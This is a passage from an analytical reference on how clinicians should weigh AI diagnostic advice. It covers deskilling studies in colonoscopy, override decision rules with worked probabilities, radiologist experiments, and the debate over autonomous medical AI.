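She reports a scar if nobody will see the AI's mark, but orders the follow-up if the mark is on the record, although she is still 95 per cent sure that the patient doesn't need it. With the record, she has to be more than 97 per cent sure before reporting a scar, whereas 93 per cent would be enough without it. A researcher counting overrides would see her give way to the AI and could easily mistake this for self-doubt.

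Fear of blame should make clinicians follow an AI's warnings more than its reassurances. If a radiologist thinks a shadow is cancer but the AI hasn't marked it, her safest course is still to order more tests. A dermatologist in Partridge and colleagues' study said they would cut out a lesion they had doubts about, even if an AI called it benign. A breast radiologist in Lebovitz's study said she wouldn't cancel a biopsy just because the software had marked nothing.

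Clinicians who have lost faith in their own judgement should be more willing to accept both the AI's warnings and its reassurances, such as a finding that a worrying shadow is harmless. Researchers could therefore count how often clinicians override each. If clinicians increasingly accept the warnings but keep rejecting the reassurances, fear of blame is a more likely cause than self-doubt. If they increasingly accept both, self-doubt becomes more plausible, though they may have learned that the AI is usually right.

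## Do clinicians get worse without AI, so that self-doubt would be justified?

A clinician who doubts herself after working with AI may be right to, if she has become worse at working without it. One study suggests that this happened to experienced endoscopists in Poland within a few months. Studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline, and medical novices in China became more accurate after practising with AI. Clinicians say in surveys that they fear losing their skills, but these surveys don't measure their performance.

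### The Polish study

Late in 2021, four Polish endoscopy centres began using software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on for some days and off for others, so their endoscopists still performed some examinations without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) retrospectively compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, while the endoscopists were getting used to it.

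The researchers judged the endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma. The rate is an indirect measure of skill because nobody can count the adenomas an endoscopist missed. It also varies with the patients, and in this study it was 36 per cent for those aged 60 or over and 15 per cent for younger ones.

The 19 endoscopists had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795) before the software was introduced and 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) afterwards. The confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

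The endoscopists found about six advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. The adenomas they stopped finding may therefore mostly have been minor ones, though these numbers are too small to rule out a real change in how many dangerous growths they found.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while AI was on, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support. If they are right, "deskilling" may be too strong a word for what happened. In three months, an endoscopist with decades of experience could easily get out of the habit of searching every fold of the bowel, but she is unlikely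 to forget what an adenoma looks like. The habit should also be quicker to recover than a lost skill would be.

### Other reasons detection might have fallen

The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The biggest change was in workload, which rose from 795 of these colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists.

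Endoscopists with almost twice as many patients might have spent less time on each. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking, so they couldn't check. The extra patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

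The fall was also much larger among women. The five women endoscopists' detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. The women performed about a quarter of the colonoscopies but account for roughly two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women so much more. Something particular to a few people or one centre may have contributed, although subgroups this small often produce odd results.

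Detection fell at all four centres, and it fell furthest at those with the highest rates at the start. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the larger falls could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But that effect should also have raised detection at the centres that started low.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation for the Polish result and calls the result an early signal. The review found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after using AI. The Polish result is therefore a good reason to look for deskilling elsewhere, though it is only weak evidence that AI has made endoscopists worse.

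### When the baseline moves

The study also reported a detection rate for days when the AI was on, which complicates the usual way of measuring how much AI helps.

| | AI off | AI on |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | 28.4% (226 of 795) | Not available |
| Three months after | 22.4% (145 of 648) | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

A trial that looked only at the later period would compare 25.3 with 22.4 per cent and report that AI raised detection by about three points. But the same endoscopists had found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before they had any AI. AI-supported care came out ahead in the later period only because unaided care had fallen. (Either three-point difference could be chance.)

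Budzyń and colleagues argue that in many randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy, using AI may have made endoscopists less careful on the days without it. If so, trials in which they alternated compared AI-supported care with unusually poor unaided care, and so overstated the AI's advantage.

How far this applies in Poland depends on why detection fell. If it fell only because endoscopists had come to rely on AI, their detection rate with AI should be compared with the 28.4 per cent they achieved before, and AI brought no improvement. If it fell because clinics were busier or patients were different, detection would have fallen on AI days too. The rate with AI should then be compared with the rate without it in the later period, and AI may have helped a little.

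The detection rate on AI days gives some support to the second explanation. Budzyń and colleagues mention a randomised trial in which the same device raised detection by about 20 per cent in relative terms. A similar gain would have raised the Polish endoscopists' rate from 28.4 to about 34 per cent, but it was only 25.3 per cent. Something may therefore have lowered detection on all days, with or without AI. However, the endoscopists may have searched less carefully when the AI was on, or the earlier trial may have overestimated the device's effect.

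Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing AI users with clinicians who have never had the AI. Calafiore reports that 547 endoscopists in the US Veterans Affairs study worked at facilities without the devices. Reliance on the devices therefore can't have lowered the rate at those facilities.

A changing baseline can mislead clinicians as well as researchers. Suppose a Polish endoscopist had noticed that she found more adenomas on days with AI than on days without it. She might have concluded that the AI made her better than she had ever been alone, even though she had found more adenomas unaided the previous autumn than she now found with AI.

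### Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. This count is easier to record than the adenoma detection rate because it doesn't require a laboratory to examine the polyp.

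| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced endoscopists, who had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, found more polyps while they had AI. They seem to have kept about half of that gain after the AI was removed, but the three who had found polyps least often at the start performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The remaining gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for who had performed each examination. The experienced endoscopists' detection rates did not change significantly at any stage. Three of them found polyps more often in the last phase than in the first, and three less often.

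Pedersen and colleagues conclude that AI neither improved nor damaged the endoscopists' unaided performance. This contradicts the Polish results less directly than it seems to, because when researchers measured the Polish endoscopists' unaided work, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that unaided performance may decline while people use AI and recover once they stop, which would fit the idea that the Polish endoscopists had lost concentration rather than skill.

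The Norwegian study could also have missed a decline. Its confidence interval for the experienced endoscopists runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. It excluded polyps under five millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish endoscopists stopped finding. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

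Even a flat result is hard to interpret for the inexperienced endoscopists. Their last phase came about 17 months after their first, on average, and people who are still learning might be expected to improve in that time, so AI could have kept them from improving without making them worse. The group also performed only 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to rule out a modest change.

The Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation because AI-supported and unaided examinations were done side by side. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers 2021 to 2023 at a single centre that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. It compares similar patients who had colonoscopies with or without AI.

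According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies. Endoscopists who had previously found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients continued to improve at unaided colonoscopy, while those who had started below 25 per cent showed no significant change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study "a reassuring signal".

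Pedersen and colleagues are less reassured. They argue that endoscopists may get better or worse over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. Without AI, the better endoscopists might have improved faster, and the weaker ones might have improved instead of standing still. The study does make it seem less likely that a large decline like the Polish one is universal. But none of the three studies followed similar endoscopists who had no AI, so none can show how AI affected skill.

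### Novices who learned from AI

The best evidence that AI can improve unaided work comes from medical novices, who had little skill to lose. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at a large teaching hospital in China, where novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. The AI outlined suspicious nodules and gave their measurements and the probability that they were cancerous.

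In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 336 novices, with an average age of about 23, to train with or without the AI and then to diagnose 30 cases with or without it. The AI was right on about 85 per cent of these cases.

| Average number correct out of 30 | Tested without AI | Tested with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without AI | 20.3 | 22.6 |
| Trained with AI | 21.3 | 24.4 |

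Training with AI led novices to make about one more correct diagnosis in 30 when they later worked alone. The gain is small, but it is the opposite of deskilling. Novices who trained with AI also made better use of it in the test. They rejected its correct answers less often than the others did (16 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent) and its wrong answers just as often, about two-thirds of the time.

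The second experiment, with 240 novices, tested whether people could learn from AI while using it to diagnose cases, rather than during training. Those who had AI for earlier cases did better on later ones, when they no longer had it. They were also less likely to make the same mistakes as one another, which matters when several doctors discuss a case, because doctors who make the same mistake can't correct each other. In the first experiment, by contrast, novices who had AI during training shared more errors than those who had it only for the test.

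*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit in colonoscopy. Endoscopists who had trained with detection software later performed better independently than those who had trained without it. But the study looked back at only six endoscopists, so the AI-trained ones may have been more talented.

These results don't show that an experienced radiologist would keep her skill. A novice can learn from an AI that outperforms her, but an expert has less to learn from it and more skill to lose if she practises less.

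### Giving up sooner

Brief use of AI can make people less willing to try, at least when it gives them the answers. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of about 15 minutes each, with 1,222 US adults who were not clinicians. Some participants had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar while they worked on fractions or reading questions. It already had the answer to each fraction problem, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or answering incorrectly.

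| Last three problems, without AI | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (could be chance) |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The harm is probably smaller than the first experiment suggests. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers, so more of them remained in that group than in the control group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI was available. The gap between the groups in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6.

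In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they used the AI mainly to get answers. These participants solved 65 per cent of the last problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group, and those who didn't use the AI solved 89 per cent. People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with. But the groups had performed similarly on the initial test, so a large difference in ability is unlikely.

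Clinicians can't skip a patient as easily as participants in these experiments could skip a fraction problem. But they can order another test or pass a hard case to a colleague, and they might do so sooner if they have got used to quick answers. Participants faced no consequences for giving up, so the effect may be weaker in a hospital. The researchers also tested people immediately after they lost the AI, so the effect may wear off within hours.

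### What separates learning from loss

The lung scan novices and the people who asked for answers to fractions both worked with an AI that was better than they were. The difference may be how much thinking the AI left them to do. The lung AI marked what it had found and estimated how likely it was to be cancer, but the novices still had to make the diagnosis. In the first experiment, those who had trained without AI and were then tested with it went against its answer in 30 per cent of cases, so they were not simply copying. The fraction AI could give a finished answer, which most people used.

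Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which school pupils practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version that tutored them instead of solving the problems did less harm.

Feedback helps people only if they have worked out an answer themselves. In the fraction experiments, both groups saw the right solution whenever they gave a wrong answer. The AI group rarely learned anything this way, because answers copied from the AI were usually right. When a copied answer was wrong, the correction didn't show people a mistake in their own reasoning.

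Answering before the AI does probably also helps. He and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that AI does more damage when its help arrives before people have tried to understand the problem. But their own novices learned from scans that carried the AI's marks, so answering first can't be essential. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues compared giving the same AI help before and after people answered, so neither study shows how much the order matters.

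By these standards, AI-supported colonoscopy is a poor way to practise looking for polyps. The AI's box can appear while the endoscopist is still searching, so she often has not made a judgement of her own to compare with it. The laboratory tells her whether the polyps she removed were adenomas, but she gets no feedback on the ones she missed. She can also search less carefully without noticing an immediate difference, because the AI is searching too.

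### Would clinicians know that they had got worse?

Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas and Pedersen and colleagues counted polyps, but neither team asked the endoscopists how confident they were. Liu and colleagues report no confidence ratings either, and someone who skips a fraction problem may think she can't solve it or may not want to bother.

He and colleagues collected confidence ratings but combined them with accuracy in a single score. Novices who had trained with AI averaged 98 on this score when they worked without it, compared with 77 for those who had trained without it. The AI-trained novices were right more often, which would raise the score by itself, so the difference in scores doesn't show whether they had become more confident in themselves.

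Like the gains in the Veterans Affairs study, the Polish decline was too small for one endoscopist to notice in her own results. Each endoscopist performed about 42 unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 34 after, so few that chance alone would typically change her detection rate by about ten percentage points. She would need about 800 in each period, roughly as many as all 19 endoscopists performed together, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a six-point fall.

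Her confidence could therefore stay high while her detection fell, or drop even though her detection hadn't changed. GI & Hepatology News reports that a quarter of the endoscopists surveyed in the Veterans Affairs study worried about relying too much on the AI. They weren't necessarily the ones whose unaided work had suffered, if anyone's had.

If the fall in adenoma detection in Poland was real and AI caused it, endoscopists there would have been right to trust their unaided examinations less, because they were finding adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients than before. But the sensible response would have been to search more carefully and practise without the AI. Relying more on the AI would not have restored their old detection rate, since even with AI they found adenomas less often than they once had without it.

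If she were more like the experienced Norwegians, who showed no clear decline, the same self-doubt would probably be unwarranted. She can't tell from how confident she feels which group she resembles. Her department could find out more by pooling everyone's unaided results from before and after it introduced AI, if it kept the earlier records and still performs some colonoscopies without AI.

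## When should a clinician overrule an AI that is usually right?

A clinician who knows how accurate she and the AI are can work out whose answer to trust when they disagree. If the AI is more accurate, she should usually defer to it. But if she always defers, she will also accept the AI's answer in cases where it is wrong and she is right.

### The rule for a yes-or-no finding

Let *h* be the clinician's chance of being right about a particular case before she sees the AI's answer, and let *a* be the AI's chance of being right about it. Suppose for now that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong when she is. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Either she is right and the AI is wrong, which has a probability of h × (1 − a), or the AI is right and she is wrong, which has a probability of a × (1 − h). Dividing one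 by the other gives the odds in her favour:

odds that the clinician is right = [h / (1 − h)] × [(1 − a) / a]

These odds are better than even only if h is greater than a. If her only aim is to be right as often as possible, she should override the AI only when she is more likely than the AI to be right about that case.

Suppose a clinician is right 85 per cent of the time and the AI 95 per cent, and neither does better on some cases than on others. In 10,000 cases they will disagree about 1,850 times. The clinician will be right in 425 of these, or 23 per cent, and the AI in the other 1,425. She should therefore defer whenever they disagree, even though 85 per cent may be a good record.

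The rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but they seldom are. If missing a tumour is 20 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan, a clinician should order the scan whenever the chance of a tumour is above about 5 per cent. She may therefore be right to investigate a suspected tumour that the AI hasn't marked, even if she accepts that the AI is probably correct.

The rule also explains why radiologists can dismiss most of the marks made by a very accurate AI when a disease is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of scans show a tumour, and the AI marks 90 per cent of the scans with tumours and 5 per cent of those without. It is right on about 95 per cent of scans, but in 10,000 scans it will mark 90 with tumours and 495 without. A radiologist who was 99.5 per cent sure that a scan was clear should still be about 92 per cent sure after seeing a mark on it.

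### What it is worth to know when you are right

A real clinician finds some cases easier than others. Suppose the one above feels sure in 40 per cent of cases and is right in 99 per cent of those. In the rest she feels unsure and is right about 76 per cent of the time, which keeps her overall accuracy at 85 per cent. The AI is still right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of case. She could now follow any of three policies:

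| Policy | Right answers in 10,000 cases | AI errors caught (out of 500) | Correct AI answers overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defer | 9,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Override only when sure | 9,660 | 198 | 38 |
| Always keep her own answer | 8,500 | 425 | 1,425 |

When the clinician disagrees with the AI, she is right 84 per cent of the time if she feels sure, but only 14 per cent of the time if she feels unsure. If she overrules the AI only when she feels sure, she reaches 96.6 per cent accuracy, which is higher than she or the AI can reach alone.

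Suppose she then loses confidence in the readings she used to feel sure about and starts deferring to the AI on every case. Accuracy falls by only 1.6 percentage points, to 95 per cent, and her hospital might not notice. But she used to catch about 40 per cent of the AI's errors and now catches none, and wrong answers rise by almost half, from 340 to 500.

Trusting herself too much would be far worse, because accuracy would fall to 85 per cent if she kept her own answer every time. Feeling sure is also useful only if she is right more often than the AI when she feels it. If she were right in 90 per cent of her "sure" cases instead of 99, overriding the AI in them would give worse results than deferring to it.

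The clinician accepts most of the AI's errors even under the best of the three policies. She is right to defer in all 6,000 cases where she feels unsure, although the AI is wrong in 300 of them.

Her overrides can also become harmful if the AI improves while her own accuracy stays the same. If she is right in 99 per cent of the cases where she feels sure, she should defer in those too once the AI is right in more than 99 per cent of them. She can't tell from the AI's overall accuracy when that has happened. An AI that is right 95 per cent of the time overall might be right in 99.5 per cent of the cases where she feels sure and 92 per cent of the others. If she overrode that AI whenever she felt sure, overall accuracy would fall from 95 to 94.8 per cent.

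### When both make the same mistakes

The calculation assumed that the clinician's errors and the AI's were independent, but both often look at the same image, and a blurred one can mislead them both. In the invented hospital from the start of this reference, the radiologist was right on 880 scans out of 1,000 and the AI on 920. If their errors had been independent, they would both have been wrong on about ten scans and disagreed on about 181, and she would have been right in 39 per cent of those disagreements. In fact they were both wrong on 50 scans, so they disagreed on only 100, and she was right in 30 per cent of those.

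The rule still holds when the clinician and the AI make the same mistakes. Cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect which of them is right more often, so whoever is more accurate on a given kind of case is also right in most of their disagreements about it. Suppose that whenever the clinician in the table feels sure but is mistaken, the AI makes the same mistake. If she overrode the AI whenever she felt sure, she would catch 160 of its errors instead of 198, but she would never overrule a correct answer, so accuracy would still be 96.6 per cent.

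Shared errors do change how much a clinician should read into the AI's agreement with her. If she is right 85 per cent of the time, the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, they are right 99 per cent of the time when they agree. If she makes every mistake that the AI makes, and some of her own, they are right only 94 per cent of the time when they agree. The AI's agreement will reassure her just as much in either case. If her first impressions move closer to the AI's answers over the years, as people's credit ratings did in the experiments described earlier, she will move from the first case towards the second, where agreement is less reliable.

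### What radiologists do with a better AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well radiologists combine their own judgement with an AI's. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each finding, sometimes with the AI's probabilities on screen and sometimes without. For some cases, they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers, so accuracy here means agreement with experts.

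The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet giving them its predictions did not improve their average performance. The average gap between their probabilities and the AI's did shrink by 18 per cent. Giving them the clinical history did help, which suggests that radiologists can use information the AI lacks.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source. They worked with logarithms of odds, which turn the multiplication in the rule into addition:

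log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from her own reading)

If someone combined her own judgement with the AI's prediction perfectly, and counted only what the AI added to her own reading, b and d would both equal 1. In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction about a quarter of its proper weight (b = 0.26) and their own judgement nearly its full weight (d = 0.88).

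In the worked example, the clinician is 85 per cent sure of her answer when an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time contradicts her. Her confidence should fall to 23 per cent, but with the radiologists' weights it would fall only to 68 per cent and she would keep her answer. She would override the AI whenever she had started out more than about 70 per cent sure, although the right threshold is 95 per cent.

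The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as if it were independent of what they had already seen. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow, takes it into account, and still thinks pneumonia unlikely. The AI then gives pneumonia a probability of 30 per cent because of the same shadow. That is higher than the usual rate of pneumonia, so she raises her estimate, although she had already counted the shadow. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 per cent, where a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

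This double counting did the most harm in cases the radiologists had already read well. AI predictions improved their assessments when they had been unsure, but worsened them when they had been confident that a finding was absent, even though the radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray, given how radiologists actually behave. The best arrangement left most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who could not see the AI's prediction, and hardly any to a radiologist using AI. For one common finding, radiologists took part in about half of cases even if a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful, and they mostly worked without the AI. Under this arrangement, radiologists would rarely see an AI prediction that they could overrule.

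Working with a better AI does not seem to have intimidated these radiologists. Before they started, they saw how the AI compared with radiologists in earlier research and went through 50 examples of its output, and they still relied mainly on their own judgement. But they used it on a limited number of cases, and nobody asked whether they had come to doubt their general ability. The AI was also an academic system from 2019, and radiologists might give more weight to a better one.

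### Does calibration help?

The worked example suggests that clinicians need to know how often they are right. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalyses data from the same 227 radiologists to test whether those with better calibration gained more from AI. It compares each radiologist's average confidence without AI with how often they were right. A smaller gap means better calibration.

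Across 15 findings, radiologists' accuracy was 90.1 per cent without AI and 90.6 per cent with it. Among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about half a percentage point more from AI, which is as much as the average radiologist gained. Less accurate radiologists also gained more, after allowing for calibration. An earlier experiment, which Martin co-authored, had the same results when members of the public judged whether people in photographs were over 21.

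The finding is encouraging but fragile. Martin did not register the analysis in advance, and the link with calibration could be chance under several reasonable alternative analyses, including one with a stricter measure that compares stated probabilities with outcomes band by band. The finding also can't show that self-doubt is harmful, because Martin's score treats overconfident and underconfident radiologists alike, and when he separated them, the difference between the two groups could have been chance.

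The worked example depends on whether a radiologist can tell the cases she got right from the ones she got wrong, and the score doesn't measure that either.

### Overrides in a working hospital

Radiologists may become more willing to accept an AI's findings as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while their hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year.

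The radiologists may have lost confidence in their own readings, or they may have learned that the AI deserved more weight than they had been giving it. If they had at first given it too little weight, like the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, rejecting fewer of its findings would have been an improvement. Patient mortality did not change, but it is only a rough measure of whether the radiologists were now accepting the right findings.

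Some radiologists rejected half of the clots that the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Both habits could be right only if the radiologists differed just as much in skill or in the patients they saw. Women were six percentage points less likely than men to override the AI.

Radiologists also overrode the AI in the opposite direction, by diagnosing clots it had not flagged. In 54 per cent of these patients' follow-up scans, taken within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably mistaken. But treatment can also dissolve a clot, and doctors choose which patients to scan again, so this figure doesn't measure how often the radiologists were right.

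### The case for leaving the clinician out

If clinicians can't tell when to overrule an AI, patients might do better if they didn't try. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued this in August 2026 in the medical journal JAMA, under the title *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI already rivals or beats physicians at five tasks: questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
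2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
3. People tend to distrust and override algorithms, even when they know the algorithms are more accurate, and highly trained experts do so most.
4. Physicians' skills are likely to decline as they use AI, while AI keeps improving.
5. Physicians who step in to correct the AI will therefore probably make care worse.

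epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports a prediction that AI will be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" kinds of care by 2030. The prediction excludes radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there.

Emanuel and his co-authors base their claim about people and AI working together mainly on a 2024 analysis that pooled 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics, combining people with AI improved results where people had been better than the AI, but where the AI had been better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. This is a weaker result because the two may have done equally well.

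These findings describe what people have done so far, but they are not inevitable when two judgements are combined. The clinician in the worked example is ten points less accurate than the AI and still improves on it, because she overrides it only when she is sure. She will improve on it as long as more than half of her overrides are right. The chest X-ray data also support this. When Agarwal and colleagues statistically combined each radiologist's reading with the AI's prediction, the results were more accurate than the AI's alone. The radiologists had useful information, but they did not combine it properly with the AI's prediction.

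Clinicians can also get better at combining their own judgement with an AI's output. In the trials of GPT-4 described earlier, physicians with an ordinary version scored far below the AI alone, while physicians with a customised version nearly matched it. That weakens the case for removing the physician, but it is not a reason to add one, since the AI alone still scored slightly higher.

Two of the JAMA article's four authors would profit if health systems accepted its argument. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that their co-author Emanuel, a bioethicist, had dismissed Vinod Khosla's predictions about AI for years before changing his mind. These commercial interests are a reason to check which evidence the argument leaves out, though they don't make it wrong.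 Emanuel and his co-authors dismiss an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But the experiments behind their main claim about combining people with AI date from 2024 or earlier, so they used old systems too. They could reply that those experiments are about how people treat advice, which changes more slowly than AI does.

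### Simulated patients and unusual ones

Critics of the article object most often that its evidence comes from simulations. In one study it cites, physicians judged that Google's AMIE system brought out patients' complaints well in 97 per cent of consultations, and human physicians in 50 per cent, but actors played the patients. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, adds that improving measurable steps, such as choosing tests or following guidelines, does not necessarily improve patients' care. He points to the Kenyan trial in which AI improved the notes and treatment plans but made no clear difference to treatment failure.

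Robert Wachter, a physician whose book on AI helped to prompt the JAMA article, accepts more of its argument than most critics do. He agrees that AI will often beat doctors when it has "a curated set of facts", and that doctors may then hinder it. But he doubts whether AI can collect those facts from patients, who often don't know which of their symptoms matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described a case to it than when it received a written summary.

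In a reply published in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople in the Oxford study were describing someone else's symptoms. One of them changed "the worst headache of my life" to a "bad headache", which a real sufferer would be unlikely to do. They also cite a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients online before they saw a physician. The AI's treatment recommendations were better than the physicians', even though the physicians had access to the AI's recommendations. This is their best evidence, because the patients were real and no expert had tidied up their stories. But the study compares recommendations, not patient outcomes, so Ranji's objection still applies.

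Wachter now agrees that AI will eventually learn to make sense of a messy case, but he argues that doctors do much more than diagnose. He compares them to doormen, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because they also took in parcels and listened to complaints. That is a good reason to keep doctors, but it doesn't justify letting them overrule the AI's diagnosis, because a doctor can defer to the AI on the diagnosis and still explain bad news kindly.

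Overrides are more likely to be justified when a patient is unusual. Emanuel and his co-authors concede that in a few recent studies physicians matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features. If a clinician can recognise such cases, she may be more likely than the AI to be right about them, even if the AI is far better overall. For example, she may know that an operation missing from a patient's record explains the odd shape on his scan. If she only feels that a patient is unusual, the rule doesn't justify an override until she knows how often that feeling has been right.

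### Who pays when the AI is wrong?

The law generally expects physicians to exercise independent judgement when they use AI, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. In a survey by Sermo, a network for doctors, 99 per cent of respondents said that physicians should have final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. Physicians could hold this preference whether or not their overrides help patients.

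Clinicians who have final authority are also responsible for mistakes they had little chance of catching. Michelle Mello, a legal scholar at Stanford, asks whether it is fair to make a physician the human in the loop when the AI "was right the last 20 times" and then fails. Wachter recounts her question in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026).

Twenty correct answers in a row are also weaker evidence of an AI's accuracy than they seem. An AI that is right 95 per cent of the time has about a 36 per cent chance of such a run, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time has about an 82 per cent chance. The physician can't tell from her own experience which of the two she is using, but in the worked example the difference determines whether she should override the AI when she feels sure.

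The clinician in that example correctly defers in 6,000 cases and accepts 300 wrong answers as a result. Her own first answer was right in about three-quarters of those 300. A court reviewing one of these cases would see a physician who reached the right diagnosis and then abandoned it. She followed the best available policy, but only the cases in which it failed reach a court.

### Disagreeing with a more reliable source

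Philosophers have long argued about what people should believe when someone equally or better informed disagrees with them. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens applied that debate to medical AI in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2020). Two physicians who disagree can explain their reasons, and one may spot a gap in the other's. A clinician usually can't check an AI's reasoning this way, because she can't see how it reached its answer. Grote and Berens argue that the resulting uncertainty could undermine clinicians' authority as experts and encourage them to defer to the AI to protect themselves from blame.

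The override rule requires only a track record from the AI, not reasons. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga defends much the same approach to disagreements between people. He argues that your confidence in your own view should match the chance you would have given yourself, before thinking the question through, of being right if the two of you disagreed in these circumstances. The clinician in the worked example would have put her chance of being right in such a disagreement at 23 per cent, or 84 per cent if she also felt sure.

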